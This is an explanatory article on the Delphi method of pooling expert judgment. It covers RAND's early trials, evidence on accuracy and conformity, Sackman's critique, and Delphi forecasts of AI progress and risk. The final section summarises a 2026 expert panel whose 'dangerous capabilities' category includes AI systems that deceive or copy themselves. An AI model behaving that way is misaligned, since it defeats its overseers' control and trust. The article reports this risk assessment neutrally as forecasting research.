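# The Delphi method and its use and critics in AI forecasting

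## What the Delphi method is and how RAND tested it

The Delphi method is a procedure for combining the judgments of a panel of experts into one estimate. Organisers send every panelist the same questionnaire, summarise the answers, and send the questionnaire again with the summary so that panelists can revise their answers. Each pass through the questionnaire is called a round. After two or more rounds, the organisers report a statistic, usually the median of the last answers, as the group's view. The panelists answer anonymously and do not have to meet. Companies and public agencies began using the method in the 1960s to forecast technology and plan policy, and researchers now use it to estimate the risks of artificial intelligence.

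The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer tried it there in the early 1950s on a Cold War problem. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that seven experts had to choose a set of industrial targets and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest in the first round, but only about three times the lowest in the last. Although their estimates had converged, the experts' target lists had only the steel industry in common. The results did not appear in open print until about ten years later, when *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the exercise.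 Nobody could check whether the final number was more accurate than the first one, and much of RAND's later testing addressed that question.

### Three features, and what they exclude

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, defines the procedure by three features and pairs each with a fault of committees.

The Delphi method uses anonymity to counter the influence of dominant individuals. In a meeting, the person who talks most has a large influence on the outcome, but Dalkey saw very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. Delphi panelists answer by questionnaire or computer and do not learn who gave which answer.

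Iteration with controlled feedback is meant to reduce what Dalkey calls noise, which is talk that sounds relevant but serves the interests of the speakers or the group. Between rounds, panelists see only what the organisers show them, usually the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) and the two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The span between the quartiles, called the interquartile range, holds the middle half of the answers and is the standard measure of disagreement. If this range narrows from round to round, the panel is converging.

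Dalkey's third feature, the statistical group response, is meant to reduce pressure to conform. The group's answer is an aggregate of the final individual answers, so nobody has to sign an agreed text, and the answer of a panelist who still thinks the others are wrong is counted. But Gordon and Helmer (1964) conceded in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that showing people the range of opinion still exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure".

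These features settle most borderline cases. A one-round survey of experts is not Delphi, even if it is anonymous and ends in a median, because no respondent reacts to the others' answers. A committee that votes is not Delphi either, even if the ballot is secret, because the discussion beforehand leaves room for dominant talkers and noise, and the vote selects an option without summarising everyone's estimate. A panel that makes private estimates, meets to discuss them and then estimates again is closer to Delphi, since it has rounds and may report a median, but the meeting ends the anonymity and the organisers no longer control the feedback. When Dalkey ran an experiment of this kind, he labelled the change after written feedback "Delphi" and the change after talk "discussion". Such a panel still counts as expert elicitation, the general name for structured ways of getting numerical judgments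 from experts. Delphi panelists may argue in writing, giving their reasons and rebutting each other's, provided that the organisers collect the text and pass it on without names.

### The 1964 forecasting study

Gordon and Helmer's study made the method widely known. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants; the outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. The automation panel also estimated when intelligent machines would arrive. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, about the next fifty years.

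One item from the science panel shows how the procedure worked and how hard its results can be to interpret. In the first round, the organisers asked for inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They condensed the replies into 49 items, including the popular use of drugs to control personality. In the second round, each panelist divided the probability of each item among a series of time intervals, and the organisers calculated the year by which that panelist gave the event an even chance. These years varied widely for the drug item. The organisers suspected that panelists were reading the question differently, so they reworded it twice.

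| Round | What the item asked about | Median year | Quartiles | Questionnaires the panel returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Popular use of personality-control drugs | 2050 | 1984–2050 | 11 |
| 3 | Widespread, accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions | 2000 | 1980–2033 | 18 |
| 4 | The same, now excluding alcohol and asking about specific changes in personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | 23 |

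Over three rounds the median moved 67 years earlier and the interquartile range shrank from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and were even less certain why the medians had shifted. They did not claim that the experts had reasoned one another into agreement.

Their caution was right, because both the question and the people answering it changed between rounds. Judging by the number of questionnaires returned, at least seven people who answered in the third round and five who answered in the fourth had skipped the round before. In the science panel, 47% of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires.

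The last shift is also hard to attribute to feedback. Before round four, the organisers told the panel that the majority expected these drugs by 2000, and that a minority expected a wait of fifty years or more because research had barely begun and the public would object. That message contained no argument for an earlier date, yet the median moved 17 years earlier. New wording and new panelists seem to explain the shift better. The starting point is also doubtful. In round two the median and the upper quartile were both 2050, so many answers were exactly that year. The last interval on the form covered everything after 2013, and 2050 may be little more than the organisers' way of coding "late".

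Gordon and Helmer compared the same individuals' first-round and fourth-round estimates of the probability of another major war. None had raised the probability, and the median panelist had cut it by a fifth. Comparing the same people rules out changes in the panel's membership as the cause, but seven months had passed between the rounds, and the organisers attributed the greater optimism to world events.

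Across all the repeated questions on four of the panels, the final interquartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it was, since the organisers had dropped a number of questions on which the first answers diverged widely, and they admitted that they could not guess whether those would have converged. Among many other faults, they acknowledged that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, that the gaps between rounds were too long, and that few panelists could have been equally competent across a whole field. They also accepted part of the complaint that focusing on the median works against a lone forecaster with a far-out view who may turn out to be right. Their answer was to press dissenters harder for reasons and let the panel criticise those reasons, even if this required an extra round.

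### Questions with known answers

In 1964, RAND could not yet score a forecast for 1983, so it turned to questions whose answers the experimenters could look up. Brown reports that in an early trial that year, RAND staff answered twenty almanac questions. One group answered over four rounds with feedback, and a control group answered twice without it. Feedback produced a sharper consensus, but the group that received it was no more accurate than the control group was on its second try.

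In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues ran a much larger series. Their subjects were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30, and they gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. How many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965? How many women marines were there at the end of the Second World War? The experimenters wanted questions that nobody could answer from memory but that everybody could approach by estimation. First-round answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured error in ratios. If *M* is the group's median and *T* the true answer, the error is

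|ln(*M*/*T*)|,

which treats an estimate of twice the true figure and an estimate of half of it as equally bad.

Pooling the panel's answers has some benefit even without feedback. If the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further off than the median is, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below it. The median is therefore always at least as accurate as half the panel. The experiments had to test whether feedback improves accuracy further.

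Between the first round and the second, the median improved on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and got worse on 51. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, the probability of a split this uneven would have been below 1%. Declines did not outnumber improvements in any of the eleven groups. The typical improvement was small, though, and Dalkey himself called it not particularly impressive.

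Two groups answered the questions again without feedback, to test whether reconsidering alone improves answers. In one group nine medians improved and nine got worse, and in the other four improved and seven got worse, so reconsidering alone did not help. Dalkey says the same groups definitely improved when they received feedback in a third round, but his figures support this for only one of them, in which nine medians improved and five got worse. In the other, six improved and six got worse.

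The evidence that Delphi is more accurate than face-to-face discussion is weaker than its reputation suggests. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty questions, with each group doing half by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four, and Dalkey says the result is not significant on its own. In another experiment, 23 people received written feedback and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while the discussion that followed improved nine and worsened eight.

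Dalkey also relied on a study by Robert Campbell, in which students forecast 16 economic indices for early 1966. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and less accurate on two. This is the most striking result of these trials, and it involved real forecasts. But the rival groups worked in whatever way they liked, so the study compares Delphi with informal practice and provides little evidence about well-run discussion. Together, these trials support Dalkey's modest conclusion that discussion showed no advantage over a plain statistical average. His stronger suspicion, that discussion usually makes estimates worse, is based on little data.

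Giving reasons, the remedy Gordon and Helmer proposed, did not improve accuracy either. In one experiment, panelists whose second-round answers fell outside the first-round interquartile range had to explain them, and the whole group saw a summary of the explanations before round three. This group was no more accurate, and improved no more, than a control group that saw only medians and quartiles. In the face-to-face comparison, where the questionnaire sessions also included reasons, the answers were most accurate in round two and got worse afterwards. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that most of the convergence also occurs between the first and second rounds.

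This finding is limited because the students had only opinions to share, while an expert's reasons may contain facts that the rest of the panel lacks. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) supplied a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles, and accuracy rose by a statistically significant margin.

The series also tested refinements that panel organisers still consider. One was to rely on the panelists who rated themselves most competent or most confident, but that subgroup did not beat the full group in any experiment. The whole panel's average self-rating was more useful, because the group tended to be closer to the truth on questions where it felt surer. Asking for ranges also looked promising. When 30 students gave a low, middle and high estimate for each question instead of a single number, feedback improved the median on ten questions and worsened it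 on one, though that experiment had no control group.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to experts or to predictions about the future. Dalkey cited other experiments in which predictions seemed to behave much like almanac estimates, but he wanted more controlled work to confirm this. His students were most accurate when they had about thirty seconds per question, which he gave as an example of a result that should not be generalized. In *Delphi Assessment*, published five years later, another RAND researcher, Sackman (1974), still judged the conventional method scientifically unvalidated.

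### How feedback moves the group's answer

Dalkey's most lasting contribution may be his explanation of why the group's answer improves. For each question, he divided the panel into holdouts, who repeat their first answer in round two, and swingers, who change it. People are more likely to change an answer the further it is from the first-round median, so the holdouts tend to cluster near the middle. They also tend to start out more accurate than both the swingers and the group as a whole.

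In an invented example, a panel of ten estimates a quantity whose true value is 100. Four holdouts average 90 and six swingers average 40, so the group mean is 60. After the organisers report that mean, the holdouts keep their answers and the swingers move halfway toward it, to an average of 50. The group mean rises to 66. It would have reached 72 if the swingers had gone all the way to 60. Nobody has learned anything about the question. The swingers' move toward the old mean shifted the group mean toward the holdouts, who happened to be nearer the truth. As long as the holdouts are nearer and the swingers do not go past the old mean, the new mean must be better than the old. If the true answer had been 30, the same movement would have made the estimate worse.

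This explanation is incomplete because it works for means but not for medians. If every swinger moves toward the median and stops at or before it, the median doesn't change. It changed on 140 of the 220 questions, so someone must have crossed it on each of those. Dalkey also found that the full group was more accurate than its holdouts in 125 cases in the second round, up from 94 in the first. Movement toward the mean could not have caused that increase.

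Dalkey therefore described two forces on a panelist, the "pull of the median" and a pull of the true answer. Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He could not explain this, and suggested only that the group still had some information left after the first answers and that feedback somehow led panelists to use it. Perhaps people with poor answers half suspect that their answers are poor and give them up more readily.

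Feedback pulls answers toward the median much more strongly than toward the truth, which distorts the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread, so the more a group disagreed, the further off its median was likely to be. This held for averages over many questions, but the link was weak for any single question, with a correlation of 0.26. After feedback, the error was larger relative to the spread because the answers had moved toward each other faster than toward the truth. If, for example, the spread halves while the error falls by a tenth, a given spread goes with 80% more error than it did in the first round. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred".

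He suggested ways to restore the balance. Organisers could tell each panelist only where their answer ranked in the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider without giving them a number to move toward. They could also skip the second round for questions on which the first median was probably already good, since a change there was more likely to hurt than help.

A narrow range in the last round of a Delphi panel is weaker evidence than an equally narrow range in the first. Gordon and Helmer's ranges shrank by three-eighths, and some of that shrinkage may have occurred only because panelists saw the median. The first-round range is a safer guide to how unsure panelists are, because it is recorded before they know what the others think.

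## Sackman's case against Delphi, the replies and later evidence on accuracy

Dalkey treated excessive convergence as a fault that organisers could correct, but his RAND colleague Harold Sackman thought the whole procedure was unsound. In *Delphi Assessment*, which he wrote for the US Air Force, Sackman urged companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles. Lexington Books published the critique in 1975 as *Delphi Critique*.

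Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies. He did not claim to know the whole literature, and he relied on illustrative examples to connect faults in the method to faults in its applications. He wrote that he had "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results were unreliable and invalid. He did not systematically compare Delphi with rival techniques such as trend extrapolation or simulation. He recommended that users replace Delphi with "demonstrably superior" questionnaire techniques, but he cited no case in which a professionally designed questionnaire had produced a better forecast than a Delphi panel.

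Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to responses, as OBrien (1978) recounts in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*. Helmer still accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and claimed only a "slight superiority" for it over other procedures. Sackman wanted fixed standards for the method, but Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff, who edited *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975), declined even to begin with a detailed definition. They thought progress had stopped once a thing could be explicitly defined, and they called Delphi "more of an art than a science". Yet the two sides agreed on a good deal, since Linstone ended the book with a checklist of eight pitfalls that included illusory expertise, sloppy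 execution, overselling and deception.

### Is a Delphi questionnaire a psychological test?

Sackman judged Delphi by the American Psychological Association's 1966 standards for tests. These required anyone who issued a test to report how stable its scores were, whom the sample represented and what evidence supported each use of the results. Delphi organisers rarely reported any of this. They printed medians and quartiles without standard errors, and Sackman found no study in which anyone had repeated a questionnaire later with a new panel.

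Sackman anticipated the objection that Delphi is a tool, and that nobody revalidates a tool each time they use it. He replied that this may be true of rulers and voltmeters, but the answers to a questionnaire depend on who fills it in and under what conditions, so every use is a new experiment.

This is a good argument for measuring reliability but a weaker one for representative sampling. A psychological test measures something about the people who take it, so it matters which population they come from. Organisers recruit a forecasting panel for what its members know about the world, and ten well-informed people may forecast better than a thousand chosen at random. But Delphi needs checking against outside facts as much as any test does.

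Sackman also overstated one of his reliability figures. In a 1969 study by McLoughlin, two groups of experts answered the same 55 questions. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino, a defender of Delphi, called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman replied that it left each median uncertain by seven years either way. But both medians contribute error to the difference between them. If the two groups were independent and equally noisy, the standard deviation of a single median was

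3.54 / √2 ≈ 2.5 years,

which makes the uncertainty about five years either way. A ten-year window is still wide for events at most about twenty years off. Besides, the figure measures only how well two panels agreed, and both could have been wrong.

### Experts and laymen

Sackman's most damaging claim was that experts often forecast no better than anyone else. In separate studies in 1938, the psychologists Cantril and McGregor asked more than 600 people in all to predict social events and found no significant difference between laymen and professionals. In a Delphi study of home communication services for Bell Canada, Bedford found remarkably few differences between 26 experts and 25 housewives. Sackman also had his graduate students rank the automation items from Gordon and Helmer's study in the order they expected them to arrive. Their rankings typically correlated with the experts' ranking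 at about 0.70.

Sackman presented the result of the classroom exercise only as a hypothesis. The students answered about six years after the experts, which gave them an advantage. A rank correlation also compares only the order of events, so two panels could agree perfectly on the order and still be thirty years apart on the date of each event.

One of his main examples from economics does not support him as well as he thought. Zarnowitz had studied eight sets of expert forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963. The experts' average error was $10 billion, or about 2% of GNP. Simply adding the previous year's increase to the latest figure gave an average error of $12 billion, which Sackman called "effectively the same". The experts' error was in fact a sixth smaller. The comparison is also between experts and a formula, so it cannot show that laymen would have done as well.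 And if the $10 billion is an average over the individual forecasters, it is an upper limit on the error of their pooled forecast. For forecasts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *x̄*, and a true value *T*,

|*x̄* − *T*| ≤ (|*x*₁ − *T*| + … + |*xₙ* − *T*|) / *n*.

The mean forecast and the average forecaster are equally accurate only when no forecasters err in opposite directions. Otherwise, the high and low errors partly cancel and the mean is more accurate. Zarnowitz's figures are therefore weak evidence against combining expert forecasts.

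Two of Sackman's other sources did compare forecasts with outcomes. In a study published in 1950, Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick asked 26 people about 152 social and technological events. The better-informed half were right 56% of the time and the others 50%. In Campbell's experiment with economic indices, the more experienced students' median was more accurate in 20 comparisons, less accurate in ten and tied in two. Both differences favoured the people who knew more, but Sackman counted them as marginal at best because neither reached the usual 5% level of significance. With samples this small, however, a real difference could easily miss that level.

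O'Brien went through a longer list of comparisons and found only one in which experts clearly did better. In that study, expert groups produced higher-quality health plans than consumers did, although the consumers' plans were more innovative. Many of the studies dealt with goals or values. Welty, for example, repeated a Delphi exercise on how technology would change American values, a question on which there may be little expertise. The original panel was made up of 58 senior scientists and science administrators. Welty used 192 engineering students, and later 43 sociology students, and found no significant difference from the original panel either time.

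There is fairly good evidence that professional standing adds little to forecasts of broad social change. The evidence is much weaker for narrow technical questions, and Sackman allowed that expertise might matter in a few highly specialised applications. Where he was right, his finding counts more against the label "expert" than against rounds and feedback, since a lay panel can follow the same procedure.

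### Consensus and conformity

Sackman argued that only first-round answers are independent, because in later rounds every panelist knows roughly what the others think. He compared Delphi to an experiment by the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People who judge the movement alone give widely different estimates. When they hear one another's estimates, they settle on a common figure within about three sessions, although the light has not moved. Delphi panels also converge in about three rounds.

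Sackman took a numerical example from McGregor's 1938 study. McGregor asked 246 people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. The middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. He then gave them membership figures for the past five years that were five times too large, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. A separate group of 376 people, who received the correct figures, mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000.

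This shows how easily a narrow range can form around a wrong number. It is weaker evidence of social pressure, because McGregor presented the false figures as facts, and people who trusted them were reasoning sensibly from bad data. Three studies that OBrien reviewed give more direct evidence of such pressure. Their organisers gave Delphi panels invented first-round results, and the average second-round answer moved toward those results, so a careless or dishonest organiser can steer a panel.

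Some panelists may also conform without changing their minds. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection, describe a Delphi in which a class of transport planners rated the importance of nine planning goals. The participants who moved closest to the most popular ratings were less satisfied with the process and found it harder to learn from the feedback. Because the rounds went quickly, few people wrote down their reasons, so the feedback was mostly charts of the ratings. Scheibe and her colleagues could not tell whether conforming had caused the dissatisfaction, but they suspected that some people had changed their ratings without changing their opinions.

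They proposed that organisers stop when the distribution of answers is stable, whether or not it is narrow. For one goal, the number of people at each rating changed by a total of 12 between the first round and the second. Each person who moves is counted twice, once for the rating they leave and once for the one they join, so the net change was six people out of 21, or 29%. Between the second round and the third it was two people, or 10%. The researchers treated anything under 15% as stable, since even people who already held the most popular rating moved about that often. The measure doesn't detect people trading places, but its advantage over the interquartile range is that organisers can report a lasting split into two camps without having to press for agreement.

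Sackman was right that standard significance tests, which assume independent answers, become hard to apply after the first round, but this does not imply that later answers are less accurate. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) gave eight groups of students questions about events one to six months ahead and obtained usable answers to 32 of them. As with the almanac questions, feedback reduced the error slightly and the spread of answers much more. The ratio of error to spread rose on 29 of the 32 questions, typically by a factor of 1.8.

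### Vague questions and quick answers

Sackman timed himself as a panelist on three Delphi questionnaires. A Bell Canada questionnaire had 207 items, and its organiser said it should take no more than an hour. Sackman finished it in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per item, and told the organiser he had no confidence in his answers. On the other two, he spent between one and two minutes on each item.

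Sackman thought many items were too vague to deserve more time. One example was the question of when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. A panelist thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, one thinking of radio the 1920s, and one thinking of interactive computer services in the home the 1980s. Sackman called such items inkblots of the future, after the Rorschach test, because panelists supply the meaning themselves. He admitted that the example was extreme, but Gordon and Helmer had to reword their drug item twice, which shows that the problem was real.

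Sackman's evidence on speed comes from one man's timing, and organisers can correct vagueness. Sackman himself praised technical forecasts for NASA and the Air Force that included detailed assumptions and starting data.

But detailed questions take longer to answer, and volunteers drop out. In one study that Sackman cites, only 19% of the people approached answered the first questionnaire, and O'Brien found another study that lost about 80% of its panel. These losses are unlikely to be random. Bedford found that people who dropped out of a Bell Canada study were considerably more critical of it than those who stayed. Some of the agreement in a final round may therefore arise because people who disliked the questions have left.

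### Anonymity and accountability

Sackman argues that anonymity lets everyone escape blame. The organiser only reports what the experts think, the panelists are unnamed, and the client can say that he followed the best advice available. Sackman's worst example is a Delphi exercise that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little ran for the US government on how many asbestos fibres per cubic centimetre of air workers could safely breathe. According to a *New Yorker* article that Sackman cites, Dr Selikoff was the only member of the health panel who had neither worked as a paid consultant to the asbestos industry nor received its support for his research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the biological effects when studies of asbestos workers' deaths had already measured them.

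The case is serious, but its problems came from the choice of panel and from asking for opinions where data existed, not from hiding who gave which answer. Under Sackman's own definition of conventional Delphi, organisers may publish the panelists' names and affiliations while keeping individual answers private. They could disclose financial interests in the same way.

The benefits of anonymity are less clear. O'Brien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones. In 13, the answers did not differ, and most researchers who found differences thought them of little practical importance. But these questionnaires involved no feedback and no dominant colleague to resist, so the studies did not test the situation for which Dalkey wanted anonymity.

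### Delphi against averages and meetings

Sackman dismissed the RAND experiments in which Delphi had beaten discussion. Dalkey had picked his group leaders at random, which put the discussion groups at a disadvantage. Campbell's discussion groups had no chairman, a fixed time for each economic index, and compulsory open polling, so they were less free than Dalkey's account suggests. Sackman concluded that Campbell had compared Delphi with a straw man, and OBrien agreed that the design had handicapped the meetings.

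Sackman was less strict with a result that supported his case. He discounted Dalkey's result because it was not statistically significant, but he reported that face-to-face groups had done "substantially better" than Delphi groups in Farquhar's study of the manpower needed for a software project. OBrien found that this difference was not statistically significant either.

The other experiments from the 1970s had mixed results. In Holland's study, Delphi gave more accurate estimates than either a committee or a simple questionnaire. Van de Ven found that it produced more and better ideas than a meeting did. Gustafson and colleagues found no advantage, but their panelists read the written feedback in one another's presence, which removed much of Delphi's protection from group pressure. Miner compared Delphi with two other structured methods on a problem that needed both a technically good solution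 and the group's support. Delphi came last for quality and second for acceptance. O'Brien concluded that after 25 years of use the method was still unproven.

By the end of the century, the evidence had shifted in Delphi's favour. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, in which researchers combine the answers of people who do not interact, in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. If Delphi had no real advantage, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 80 times, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about once in five. The evidence that Delphi outperforms statistical groups is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it outperforms face-to-face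 groups still rests on few studies.

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured group procedures, so much of its advantage over an ordinary meeting may come from having some structure. They also warned that these results are hard to generalise because the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with their review, adds that validation studies are few and often omit details of the relevant conditions.

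A count of wins also leaves out their size. In Dalkey and Brown's groups that gave single estimates, the average error was equivalent to missing the true figure by a factor of 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after it. That would count as a win for Delphi, but few clients would pay for a second round to get such a small improvement.

### From almanac facts to long-range forecasts

Sackman argued that success on almanac questions proved nothing about forecasting. He wrote that the two tasks shared only the "trivial property" that people can have opinions about both. Dalkey and Brown's experiment is a partial answer, because they compared their predictions with earlier results from almanac questions.

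| | Almanac questions | Predictions up to about six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Median improved after feedback | 36% | 35% |
| Median stayed the same | 39% | 54% |
| Median became less accurate | 25% | 11% |
| Correlation between first-round spread and error | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Feedback did less harm on the predictions than on the almanac questions, and disagreement in the first round was a better sign of error. So the almanac results seem to apply to short-term forecasts too, at least when students answer simple questions about economic, demographic and political events.

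Companies have used Delphi for forecasts at a similar range. *Incorporating Judgments in Sales Forecasts* reports that managers at the American Hoist and Derrick Company used it to forecast sales for 1975 with an error of less than 1%, after significantly larger errors in the previous ten years. That result is encouraging but covers only one company in one year. Sackman cited a Delphi exercise that Helmer ran on the 1952 presidential election, in which the seven panelists converged after four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. Neither case is much evidence of the method's general accuracy, though the election exercise shows that a panel can converge on the wrong answer.

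None of this evidence covers the twenty- or fifty-year forecasts that made Delphi famous. Martino found that panelists' estimates spread out more the further away they placed an event, so error at six months is a poor guide to error at thirty years. He also tried to compare early Delphi forecasts, including Gordon and Helmer's, with what had happened since. But he relied on pooled opinion to decide whether the events had occurred, and Sackman objected that this was using Delphi to validate Delphi.

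Sackman's objection is hard to answer for an item such as the "widespread use" of household robots, because people can disagree about whether it has happened even after the date has passed. Organisers can avoid this problem only when they write the question, by stating what share of households must own such a robot and which published figures they will use to measure it.

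## Delphi forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

Some Delphi forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. In the 1964 study, two panels estimated when machine translation would arrive, and the automation panel also estimated when a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test. In their summary of all six panels, Gordon and Helmer described a world with automatic translating machines by 1984 and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

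### Two forecasts from 1964

Gordon and Helmer showed the forecast dates for automated translation only as bars on a graph, but they listed the events in order of median date and printed some of the medians elsewhere. On the science panel's list, automated translators fall between new ultra-light materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975). The automation panel considered a translator with correct grammar, and the event's place on its list implies a median between 1974 and 1979.

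In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) counts automated translation among the predictions that came true. Whether it came true on time depends on the prediction's wording. By the early 1970s the US Air Force had a computer system that translated Russian documents into rough English, so a generous judge could say the science panel was right. Reliably grammatical translation arrived only with the neural networks of the mid-2010s, about forty years after the automation panel's predicted date.

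The IQ forecast was also far too early. The organisers first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, then replaced this question with the IQ test because it was more precise. In round three the median was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. For round four, the organisers explained that the machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also passed on a minority's view that such a machine would arrive within twenty years because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

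Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of how better wording can produce a better consensus. But general-purpose systems that could read such questions and diagrams appeared only in the early 2020s, which is within the interquartile range from round three but more than twenty years outside the narrower range from round four.

The panelists were probably very confident, too. They also gave the year by which they were 90% sure of each event, and this was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for which they gave even odds. If that ratio held for the IQ machine, they were 90% sure of it by

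1964 + 1.8 × (1990 − 1964) ≈ 2011.

The population panel expected change too late, forecasting about 8 billion people by 2100 when the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. The two misses in the other direction therefore do not prove that Delphi panels always expect change too soon.

In 1973 Oscar Firschein and colleagues ran a Delphi survey of AI researchers that asked for separate dates for prototypes and commercial products. The distinction matters for an item like machine translation, which researchers first demonstrated publicly in 1954, some sixty years before it became reliable.

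### Surveys that ask only once

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI come from surveys rather than Delphi panels. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The respondents answered once and saw no summary of the others' answers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. The two events sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. In a Delphi study, the organisers could have shown respondents this gap and asked them to explain it.

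Recent Delphi studies of advanced AI have mostly addressed questions other than when human-level AI will arrive. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, used a real-time Delphi to study how to govern artificial general intelligence. In a real-time Delphi, panelists see the running results and can revise their answers at any time. The largest recent Delphi study of AI risk also gives no date for human-level AI.

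### The 272-expert study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panelists saw histograms of the ratings, other panelists' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. AI wrote some of the summaries.

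To qualify, a panelist needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The team emailed experts from its own database and asked panelists to nominate colleagues. It sent 826 invitations through these two channels, and 163 of the recipients took part. The other 109 or so panelists must have volunteered through a public form or come through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Only nine panelists said they worked at a frontier AI company.

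Of the 272 panelists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a much better record than in 1964, when almost half of the science panel answered only one questionnaire. The study also partly addresses Sackman's complaint that anonymity lets everyone escape blame, because many panelists are among the report's 188 named authors. However, the report does not identify who gave which answer.

Panelists had a heavy workload. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, but on average they claimed more than eight. Each risk required two forecasts of severity, seven ratings of who was vulnerable, seven of who was responsible, and 14 of which industries were exposed. A full response on eight risks therefore took 240 answers, more than the 207 on the Bell Canada questionnaire that Sackman rushed through. To save time, the organisers prefilled later rounds with each panelist's earlier answers,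 which makes it hard to tell whether panelists who kept an answer had reconsidered it.

The report gives no figures for how far the answers moved between rounds, so it provides no evidence that the feedback changed the results, let alone improved them. The researchers have published their data, so others could check whether it did.

### What the panel forecast

For each risk, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective steps. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

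| Risk | Panelists claiming expertise | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
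| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system having the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The severity scale had no category for one of the risks, harm to AI systems themselves. The researchers warn against treating the panel's low ratings of that risk as a judgment that it is unimportant.

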